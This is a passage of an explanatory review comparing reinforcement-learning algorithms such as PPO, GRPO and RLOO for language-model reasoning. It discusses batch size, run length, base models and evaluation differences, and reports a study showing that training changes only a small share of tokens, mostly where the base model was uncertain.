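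Batch size can also determine which method performs best. Wei and colleagues found that critics help most when batches are small, and Xie and colleagues list a training batch of only eight. This may partly explain why PPO did best on the logic puzzles.

Short runs favour methods that improve quickly at first. According to the fitted curves for ScaleRL, the run with 768 answers per update makes 79% of its eventual gain in the first 5,000 GPU-hours, while the run with 2,048 makes only 21%. The larger batch finishes higher, but anyone who stopped both runs at 5,000 GPU-hours would choose the smaller one.

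The starting model also affects the comparison. With the same data and settings, Search-R1 found that PPO scored eight points higher than GRPO when training started from the seven-billion-parameter base model, and one point lower when it started from the instruction-tuned version. A model that already solves most of its training problems leaves little for any algorithm to improve. Ge and colleagues, for example, found no clear difference between three ways of scaling the advantage on a problem set that their model had largely solved.

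Even the scores are hard to compare across papers. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 48.4% on GSM8K in Lian's tests and 61.1% in Carrino and colleagues' tests. The 12.7-point difference comes from how they ran the test and is larger than any gain in Lian's table. Lian also found that raising the limit on answer length from 2,500 to 16,000 tokens increased one small reasoning model's score on 500 MATH problems from 52.2% to 73.4%.

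### How few tokens change

Stable methods may perform similarly because they change the model in similar ways. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, May 2026) compared published reasoning models with their base models. The base model answered the 500 MATH problems, and the researchers checked at every position in its answers whether the trained model would have preferred a different token.

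| Base model | Algorithm | Positions with a different first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PPO | 4.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 2.3% |

When training changed the model's choice of token, the new choice was nearly always among the base model's five most likely tokens, with an average rank close to second. These changes came where the base model was uncertain, at positions with about 8 to 13 times the entropy of the others. Akgül and colleagues say that models trained with RLOO show the same pattern, but their main table covers only GRPO and PPO. The PPO model changed about four times as many tokens as the GRPO model of the same size, though all the models changed only a small share. The two models came from different projects, so the difference may not be due to the algorithm.

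The researchers then let the base model write, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed. Both models always took their most likely token, so this procedure was guaranteed to reproduce the trained model's answers word for word, and therefore its exact accuracy. The researchers take the matching accuracy as proof that those few tokens cause the whole improvement, but their control is more informative, because putting random alternatives at those positions gave no improvement. Another experiment is also more informative. In it, an adapter with less than 0.5% of the model's parameters learned to match the trained model from only 100 problems.

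Changing a small share of tokens can still have a large effect, since one different word early in a solution can change everything after it. But if GRPO, PPO and RLOO all mainly promote tokens that the base model already ranked highly, they have limited room to produce very different models. Akgül and colleagues also built a method that uses no reinforcement learning and trains only at uncertain positions, using a few hundred answers from the base model. They report that it matched or beat the fully trained models on mathematics after minutes on one GPU. On tasks where this method is enough, a comparison of policy-gradient algorithms mostly measures how quickly and reliably each one reaches performance the base model was already capable of.
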